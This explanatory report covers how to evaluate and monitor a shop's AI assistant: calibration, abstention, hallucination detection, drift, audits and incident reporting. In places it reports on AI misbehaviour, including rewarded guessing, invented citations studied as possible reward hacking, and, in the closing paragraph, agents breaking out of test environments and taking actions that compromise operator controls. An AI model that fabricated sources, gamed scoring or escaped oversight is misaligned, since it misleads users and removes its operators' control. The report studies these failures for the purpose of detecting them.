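| As tested | 0.07 | 0.181 | 0.65 |
| Attaches 75% to every answer | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| As tested, with its figures corrected to 85%, 75% and 55% | 0 | 0.176 | 0.65 |

The last row shows why discrimination matters more. Anyone with enough marked answers can correct an overconfident system by replacing "95%" with "85%". This doesn't change which answers get the highest confidence, so discrimination stays at 0.65, and raising it would take a better source of confidence. The shop should also check the correction on new questions, because the calibration error is bound to be zero on the questions used to work it out.

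Calibration error doesn't measure how often a system states falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, gives two extreme cases, both involving a model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer. The model's calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible if they are all right.

### How well models judge their own answers

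Overconfidence is common, even in systems that look up documents before they answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.318 in one such system, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged whether it knew the answer 90.7% of the time. It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always claiming to know would have been more accurate. It claimed to know the answers to about 88% of the questions it got wrong.

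To remove the effect of a habit of saying yes, Park and colleagues used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of incorrectly answered questions that it claimed to know. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, and d′ is the hit rate's position minus the false alarm rate's. A d′ of 0 is chance, about 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is nearly perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. Park and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, and raised its d′ from 0.29 to 1.02. They rewarded versions of the model that answered correctly and correctly judged whether their own answers were right.

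When a model is asked for its confidence and replies "95% sure", the figure may reflect whether the model will stand by its answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities had a discrimination of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. One of the models stated 100% confidence in more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark.

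No source of confidence is best in every setting. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets, including one in which models call tools. Performance depended on the task and the model, and the confidence figures that models gave when asked were especially variable. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results. The shop therefore has to measure discrimination on its own policy questions.

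### Deciding when to hand over

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, when an error is likely. The shop can choose a minimum confidence and have staff answer everything below it:

| The assistant answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers it would have given but passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 500 | 125 | 25% | 0 |
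| At 80% or above | 400 | 80 | 20% | 55 |
| Only at 95% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 205 |

If the assistant answers only at 95% confidence, its error rate falls from 25% to 15%, but it handles just 40% of the questions. Staff would spend most of their time on questions the assistant would have answered correctly. An error rate means little without the share of questions answered, because an assistant that passes every question to staff makes no errors.

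The best minimum confidence for letting the system answer depends on costs, and the rule is the same as for checking an alarm's flags. Suppose a staff member spends $5 of working time on each question and always gets it right. Passing a question to them saves money on average when the chance that the system is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer, exceeds $5.

Suppose a misstatement of policy costs the shop $15. Passing an answer on is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds one in three, so the shop should pass on only the answers given with 60% confidence, of which 45% are wrong. A wrong refund costs $40, which lowers the threshold to 12.5%. If the error rates are the same for refund decisions, the shop should pass on even those made with 95% confidence, because 15% of them are wrong. If it relied on the assistant's stated confidence, which implies an error rate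 of 5%, it would let the assistant decide.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for turning confidence figures into a guarantee about errors, even if the figures are badly calibrated. Suppose the assistant has to choose between a full refund, a partial refund and no refund, and gives a probability for each:

1. Staff work out the right decision in 499 past cases.
2. For each case, the shop records the probability that the assistant gave to the right decision.
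3. The shop finds the level that this probability reached in at least 450 of the 499 cases. Suppose it is 15%.
4. In a new case, the shop keeps every decision to which the assistant gives at least 15%.

The decisions kept in step 4 will include the right one at least 90% of the time. This is because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 500 cases, so it has a 450-in-500 chance of being among the top 450. In general, for n past cases and an error limit of α, the level has to hold in (n + 1)(1 − α) of them, rounded up.

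The assistant can go ahead if only one decision remains, and staff decide if two or three remain. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it does not apply separately to cases where one decision remains or to any particular group of customers.

For policy questions, which have too many possible answers to list, a related method sets the minimum confidence for answering. Suppose the shop wants at most 10% of questions to receive a wrong answer. It picks the lowest minimum for which

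(wrong answers + 1)/(questions + 1) ≤ 0.10

In the test of 500 questions, a minimum confidence of 80% gives 81/501, or 16%, which is too high. A minimum of 95% gives 31/501, or 6%, so the shop lets the assistant answer only when its confidence is at least 95%. This guarantee counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those passed to staff. Of the answers the assistant gives customers, 15% are wrong, so the shop should not advertise an error rate below 10%.

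Both guarantees hold only if new questions come from the same mix as the ones used for calibration. They lapse if the shop changes its returns policy or customers learn which wording gets them a refund. Suppose a policy change makes half of the answers given with 95% confidence wrong. Then 100 of every 500 questions get a wrong answer, twice the limit, while the assistant may still report 95% confidence in those answers. The shop would find out only by marking new answers.

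### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to how models first learn and how developers score them.

A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces some false statements even if all the text is true. They show that a model's error rate in writing valid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of recognising them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage.

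Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose models and training methods will tend to select for guessing.

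Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

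The assistant's 500 answers would earn these totals:

| The assistant answers | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 375 | 250 | 0 | −750 |
| At 80% or above | 320 | 240 | 80 | −400 |
| Only at 95% | 170 | 140 | 80 | −100 |
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the assistant scores highest by answering every question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Based on its stated confidence, it would answer the 200 questions it rated at 95%, but only 85% of those answers are right, so it would lose 100 points overall.

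The *Nature* article, a later version of the same argument, shows how accuracy can favour the worse of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly and GPT-5-mini 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. When the models were told there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

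The article also reports an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected the check. When the questions included the penalty for a wrong answer, a similar check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question.

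### Replies to Kalai and colleagues

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that no scoring system can eliminate hallucination, because hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind current language models. On their account, a transformer only continues text in a statistically likely way and has no record of which facts it lacks, so even when it writes "I don't know", it is only continuing the text. They recommend a separate program that checks each claim against trusted facts and blocks the ones it cannot confirm.

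Models' confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and GPT-5-mini's behaviour on SimpleQA shows that a model can decline many questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Outside checks are still useful. A shop, for example, can compare a refund with the order record however confident its AI assistant is.

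Studies also disagree on whether models abstain more when the stated penalty for a wrong answer rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models hardly changed how often they abstained. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question. In the *Nature* experiment, models abstained more at higher penalties. The two studies used different questions, different wording and mostly different models, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, models answered too often when the penalty was high.

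Wang and colleagues got better results when they compared the model's stated confidence with the target themselves and discarded answers that fell short, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score of all ten models they tested at penalties of 10 or more, although every average stayed below zero. The shop should likewise use ordinary software to apply the minimum confidence, and not rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure".

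Evidence that rewards cause hallucination is still incomplete. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some with only the first stage of training and others with later training. The later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply raised the rate in the models with later training but not in the others. These results fit the idea that developers have rewarded answers that look well supported.

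Before running the tests, Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be largest where inventing a source was most tempting, but it was not. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might also invent more sources when a user asks for some. An experiment that changed the reward during training could settle the question, but Naboulsi did not run one and concludes "possibly, but not proven".

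Incentives in the prompt can also affect how often a model is both confident and wrong. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), praising caution made one open model less likely to make such errors, and praising competence made it more likely. The shop should therefore measure confidence with the same instructions it will use in customer conversations.

### Semantic entropy and later detectors

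In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, a way to detect false answers from disagreement among repeated ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. They had a model answer each question ten times. A program then put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so that different wordings of one answer counted as agreement. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

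semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

If five of the assistant's ten answers give a returns period of 30 days, three give 14 days and two give 60 days, the semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten give 30 days in different words, the entropy is 0, although a method that compared exact wording would count ten different answers.

Semantic entropy had an average discrimination of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Three other methods, including a trained predictor, scored between 0.687 and 0.698. The trained predictor did even worse when its training and test questions came from different sources. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer and measured the disagreement among the answers to each question. The shop could do the same with an answer that covers the returns period, the postage and the condition of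 the goods.

Semantic entropy only detects errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the assistant's instructions contain last year's returns period, all ten answers will give the same wrong period. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors stubborn and looks for them in the model's internal activity instead.

Newer methods aim to detect errors with less computation or more accurately. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small predictors that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity without generating ten answers. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) combine the spread of meanings among several answers with the probability the model gave to each one. Their method also works for questions about images, audio and video, but it too is meant for errors that vary from one answer to the next.

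*BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer changes when someone rephrases the question. On its own benchmark, the combination reached a discrimination of 0.825 in its best run, while semantic entropy alone reached 0.595. Using the best run somewhat overstates the new method's performance, but given semantic entropy's low score here, the 0.790 it reached on the questions and models of 2024 may not carry over to others.

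### Agents on long tasks

An agent can be confident about each step of a task and still be likely to fail overall. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore assesses confidence over a whole run, using the last step's confidence, the average across steps or the lowest of any step. For a standard agent on simulated household tasks, the calibration error was 0.306 with the last step's confidence and 0.255 with the lowest.

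Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the result and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
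| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Correcting GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But its discrimination, or ability to separate its successes from its failures, was so weak that the corrected estimates would still have been little help in choosing which results to check. Discrimination was also weak in the agents that Rabanser and colleagues studied.

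Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked better than asking whether the result was correct. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success, but the change failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would drop the new information. The instruction reduced overconfidence, and discrimination rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, although with only 100 tasks these increases could be due to chance. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. The shop could afford that for refunds, where a second model could look for reasons to refuse each payment before it goes out.

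*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes another approach, training a predictor on complete runs because the final answer may show no sign of an earlier mistake, such as looking up the wrong order. The main obstacle is collecting training data, since each example requires a full run and someone to judge whether it succeeded.

### How users respond to expressed confidence

If the assistant shows customers its confidence, how they respond matters as much as whether that confidence is accurate. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but"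 had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

Without phrases that express uncertainty, people tend to trust models too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

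These experiments used exam-style questions, but a customer who asks about returning a coat and is told "I'm not sure, but you can probably return it" has to decide whether to pay for postage. In the shop's test, 55 of the 100 answers given with 60% confidence were right, so a warning on all of them would also put customers off many good answers. The *Nature* article points out that some users ignore warnings, and suggests that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than showing it with low confidence. The shop has staff who can look up the policy, so it should usually pass these questions to them.

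## Detecting failures after release

A test of 500 conversations has about a 5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Once the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, the same failure will occur about ten times a month. Test results also go out of date as the model, the shop's policies and customers' questions change. The shop therefore has to keep measuring after release.

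### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, collected the problems that people run into when they do this work. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the statements from both sources into six kinds of monitoring:

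| Kind | What it checks | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refunds that break the rules |
| Operational | Whether the service is steady across all its computers and software | Share of calls to the refund tool that time out |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of what people get | Customers who come back with the same problem |
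| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to get another customer's address |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the shop deletes old transcripts on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether people who write in a second language lose valid refunds at every shop that uses the model |

The kinds overlap, since a data disclosure could fall under at least three of them, but the shop can use the list to check for anything it has forgotten to monitor.

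The main gaps Rao and colleagues report are practical. Organisations have no agreed standards for monitoring methods and often have no correct answers to compare live outputs with. They struggle to detect drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results less applicable. They also lack established ways to share information about incidents.

The method shows what experts worry about, not how often each problem occurs. The papers date from June 2025 or earlier. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop participants' comments than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers may be neglecting the subject. Rao and colleagues describe problems but offer no procedure, so the shop has to assemble its own from methods that each miss something.

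### What to log

Every other method depends on good records. For each conversation, the shop should log:

- the time, and an identifier that also appears in the records of the payment system and the model's supplier
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the returns policy
- the messages, and each call to a tool with its result
- any refund, handover to staff or alarm
- the chance that the conversation had of being chosen for a check.

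The shared identifier matters because the records of one conversation are spread across several companies' systems. Without it, the shop might see that a customer received two payments but be unable to tell whether the assistant requested both or the payment system repeated one.

Logs also create a privacy risk. They contain the addresses and purchases that the assistant is supposed to protect, and a single leak could expose more customers than the assistant would in years. The shop could keep versions, refund amounts and the numbers of the customer records that the assistant opened, but delete the text of most conversations after 60 days, keeping it longer for those under audit or complaint. If a customer first complains after three months, however, the shop will probably have already deleted the text of the conversation.

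Even complete logs record only what happened inside the system. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a coat cannot be returned, the log will contain a short, polite conversation but no record that the customer kept a coat they didn't want.

### Random audits

Staff could mark 1,000 randomly chosen conversations each month, at a cost of $5,000. If the true rate of wrong refunds were 2%, they would find about 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. A random audit gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, and nobody has to guess which conversations are risky. It can also reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought of.

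Audits of this size are slow to reveal a change. If wrong refunds rose from 2% to 3% of conversations, the shop would lose another $40,000 a month, but comparing two monthly audits would detect the rise only about three times in ten. Comparing the new audit with the average of many earlier months would detect it about six times in ten.

For disclosures, the audit is nearly useless. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random conversations contain none is

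0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to read about 30,000 conversations, which would cost $150,000.

### Automatic alarms

A program can read all 100,000 conversations. Suppose the shop has two alarms, one for wrong refunds and one for disclosures. Each catches 90% of the failures it looks for and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations:

| | Wrong refunds | Disclosures |
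|---|---|---|
| Real failures a month | 2,000 | 10 |
| Failures flagged | 1,800 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | about 2,000 |
| Precision | 48% | 0.45% |
| Cost of checking every flag at $5 | $18,800 | about $10,000 |

The two alarms have the same sensitivity and specificity, so the whole difference in precision comes from how rare disclosures are.

The disclosure alarm may be worth having despite its precision of 0.45%. If it holds each flagged reply until staff check it, it could prevent nine disclosures and save $180,000 each month, but about 2,000 customers would have to wait for harmless replies. Staff would check about 67 flags a day and see a real disclosure roughly once every three days, so they might well start approving replies without reading them. The shop can measure this by adding invented disclosures to the queue and counting how many of them staff catch.

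A second check would reduce the workload. If another alarm with the same error rates checked the flagged conversations, and its mistakes were independent of the first alarm's, about eight real disclosures and 40 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 17%. But two language models reading the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check would work better if it used different evidence, such as whether the assistant opened a record that didn't belong to the logged-in customer.

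Alarms miss failures that their designers did not anticipate. The refund alarm also misses 200 wrong refunds a month, and the shop cannot discover this even by checking every refund the alarm flags.

### Combining random and targeted checks

Staff find more failures by concentrating on flagged conversations, but those conversations are not typical. Suppose the refund alarm flags 3,760 conversations and leaves 96,240 unflagged. Staff check 500 random conversations from each group and find 240 wrong refunds among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged. Dividing 241 by 1,000 gives a rate of 24%, about twelve times the 2% estimated by weighting each group's rate by its size.

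To correct this, the shop counts each failure as many times as the number of conversations that the checked one represents:

| Group | Conversations | Checked | Wrong refunds found | Each one represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,760 | 500 | 240 | 7.52 | 1,805 |
| Not flagged | 96,240 | 500 | 1 | 192.48 | 192 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 241 | | 1,997 |

The estimated rate is 1,997 in 100,000, or 2.0%. The margin of error is roughly 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the whole month. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. If staff had found three wrong refunds there instead of one, the estimate would have been 2.4%.

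This method works only if every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Conversations that a manager picked because they looked odd have no known chance of selection, so the shop should leave them out of the estimate. It can treat complaints as a third group and check all of them, as long as it counts a conversation with both a flag and a complaint only once.

The method can't produce a useful estimate of the disclosure rate. If staff checked every flag and found nine disclosures, then found none in a sample of 500 unflagged conversations, they could rule out only a rate above about 0.6% in the unflagged group. That group could still contain nearly 600 disclosures, so the nine found would be a minimum.

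### Tests for drift

Drift tests can run every day because they do not need anyone to mark conversations. *From metric to model*, an article about AI predictions in advertising research, distinguishes input drift, a change in what the system receives, from concept drift, a change in how those inputs relate to the right answer. It also recommends tracking accuracy separately for different groups.

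One common measure of input drift is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of the shop's conversations in October concern deliveries, 30% returns and 20% other matters. In January, the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The index is 0.20. By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The shop should base its limit on the size of the change, not on statistical significance. With 100,000 conversations a month, even an unimportant rise in returns from 30% to 31% would be highly significant.

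Changes in outputs often reveal more. If one conversation in ten ends in a refund, the assistant pays about 333 refunds a day, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 17. If an update doubled wrong refunds by adding payments the shop did not owe, the daily count would rise to about 400. The shop could notice the increase on the first day, while a monthly audit might take weeks to detect it. The shop would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a faulty batch of coats.

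Both kinds of test can miss a serious failure. If the shop shortens its returns period but leaves the old one in the assistant's instructions, customers will ask the same questions and get the same answers as before. Neither test will show any drift, but many of the answers will be wrong.

### Repeated fixed tests and the faults at Anthropic

The shop can also run the same test conversations on the live assistant every night. A lower score may come from a new model, an edited instruction or a broken tool, but it cannot come from a change in what customers ask, because the test questions stay the same. The test misses problems with new kinds of question and can miss a fault that affects only some conversations.

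Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three such faults in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
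- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.
- Also in late August, a change to the way the models choose each piece of text exposed an older software fault, which could discard the most likely piece.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not suggest a single cause. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback.

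The shop's nightly test would have had the same difficulty. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about four of the 500 test conversations. Even if the assistant failed all four, its pass rate would fall by less than one percentage point, and a test of this size reliably detects only changes of about four points or more. The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed among users. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

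Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use. It had quality problems again in March and April 2026, this time because of changes to its products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch the bug. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction about length, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

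A shop could easily make the same mistake by telling its assistant to answer in fewer than 50 words, which might leave no room for the exceptions to the returns policy. Anthropic has since begun releasing such changes gradually as a precaution. If the shop gave a new instruction to a randomly chosen 5% of conversations, it could compare them with the other 95% in the same week, so that a sale or a holiday would affect both groups equally. This doesn't guarantee that the shop would catch a fault, since Anthropic was already trying out changes on small groups before the faults of 2025.

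### User reports and incident reviews

In both of these cases, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it. But Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the complaints it receives in any month.

Reports also undercount failures that customers do not notice or that benefit them. One participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The shop can partly make up for this by phoning a random sample of customers a week after their conversations. Those who answer will not be perfectly typical either, but the shop will hear from some who would never have written in.

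When staff confirm a serious failure, they should review it while the evidence still exists. For a data disclosure, they would save the logs, reconstruct what the assistant did, and search for other conversations with the same pattern. They would then look for the cause and add a similar case to the nightly test. The search is easy to neglect, but if one customer saw a stranger's address because the look-up tool confused two order numbers, others may have seen addresses for the same reason without reporting it.

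Reviews should include near misses, such as a wrong refund that the payment system rejected. Near misses cause no harm and may be much more common than completed failures, so they can reveal a weakness earlier. But reviews can only cover events that somebody noticed.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Audits and alarms both need someone to establish the right outcome, which sometimes takes weeks. A refund may look correct until the warehouse reports that the parcel was empty. If the shop calculates January's failure rate on 1 February, the rate will be too low and will rise as the parcels arrive. To compare months, the shop should calculate each month's rate the same number of days after the month ends, for example 45. In the meantime, it can watch faster signs of trouble, such as the daily number of refunds. The shop will never learn of some failures, such as when the assistant refuses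 a valid claim and the customer accepts the refusal.

Acting on an alarm can also change the outcome that would have shown whether the alarm was right. Suppose staff check every flagged refund before payment and cancel the 1,800 that are wrong. Someone who later looks only at payments will find 200 wrong refunds, none of them flagged, and may conclude that the alarm missed every wrong refund.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied this problem in hospitals, where doctors treat patients in response to an alert and so prevent the illness it predicted. In their simulations, the more effective the alerts were, the worse they appeared to be. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed precision was about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. Their correction for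 precision amounts to

true precision = observed precision + failures prevented / cases flagged

For the shop, this is 0 + 1,800/3,760, or 48%. The shop can count the failures it prevented if staff record each cancelled refund and the reason. A hospital cannot observe which patients would have become ill without treatment, so it must estimate the number from the treatment's effect. That estimate depends on an assumption nobody can test, that treated and untreated patients have no hidden differences.

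Another solution is to withhold alerts in randomly chosen cases. In a hospital, this could put patients at risk. The shop could let 1% of flagged refunds through without a check, at a cost of about $720 a month, and use those cases to see whether staff had been cancelling the right refunds.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known failure to check a system in use occurred in US hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021.

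Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model gave an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33% and its precision 12%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, its discrimination was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

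The difference came largely from the definition of a correct prediction. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and counted its onset from the moment a doctor intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and left out scores from after a doctor had acted. A model can do well on Epic's test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, but an alert is least useful for those patients. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

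Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

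The second version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false alarms. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. The comparison also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At one site, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

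The alerts may have affected these results too, but in the opposite direction from Ansari, Baur and Admon's simulations. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after hospitals switched versions, so a large effect is less likely.

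In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, while 95, with 731 hospitals, were using the second. A published failure leads to a replacement only if each organisation acts on it.

### Sharing incident reports

A single shop may see too few failures to notice a pattern. Suppose 200 shops use the same supplier, and a fault in its software causes one disclosure at each shop every ten months. Each shop would probably treat its case as an isolated accident. If all the shops reported to one place, somebody there would see 20 similar cases a month.

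Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues for sharing incident reports about the most advanced models. A collection of reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and give evaluators real behaviour to test for. Hoefer also explains that the main argument against sharing is legal risk, because someone suing a company could use a candid report of what failed and when the company knew. Companies may therefore report late or describe their failures vaguely.

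GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and reporting rules that cover near misses. The legal protection would be easiest to defend if it covered only the report itself, so that people harmed by a failure could still claim compensation.

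Several schemes for reporting AI incidents already exist or are about to start. Most of the binding ones apply to developers of the most powerful models (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database.

| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline or status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
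| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Without undue delay |
| Practices from three US agencies, including NIST (October 2026) | Organisations training or testing advanced AI agents | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Voluntary |

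The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. Fischer and Presta find that none of the recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments clearly met the definition. The voluntary US practices are broader. They cover near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected.

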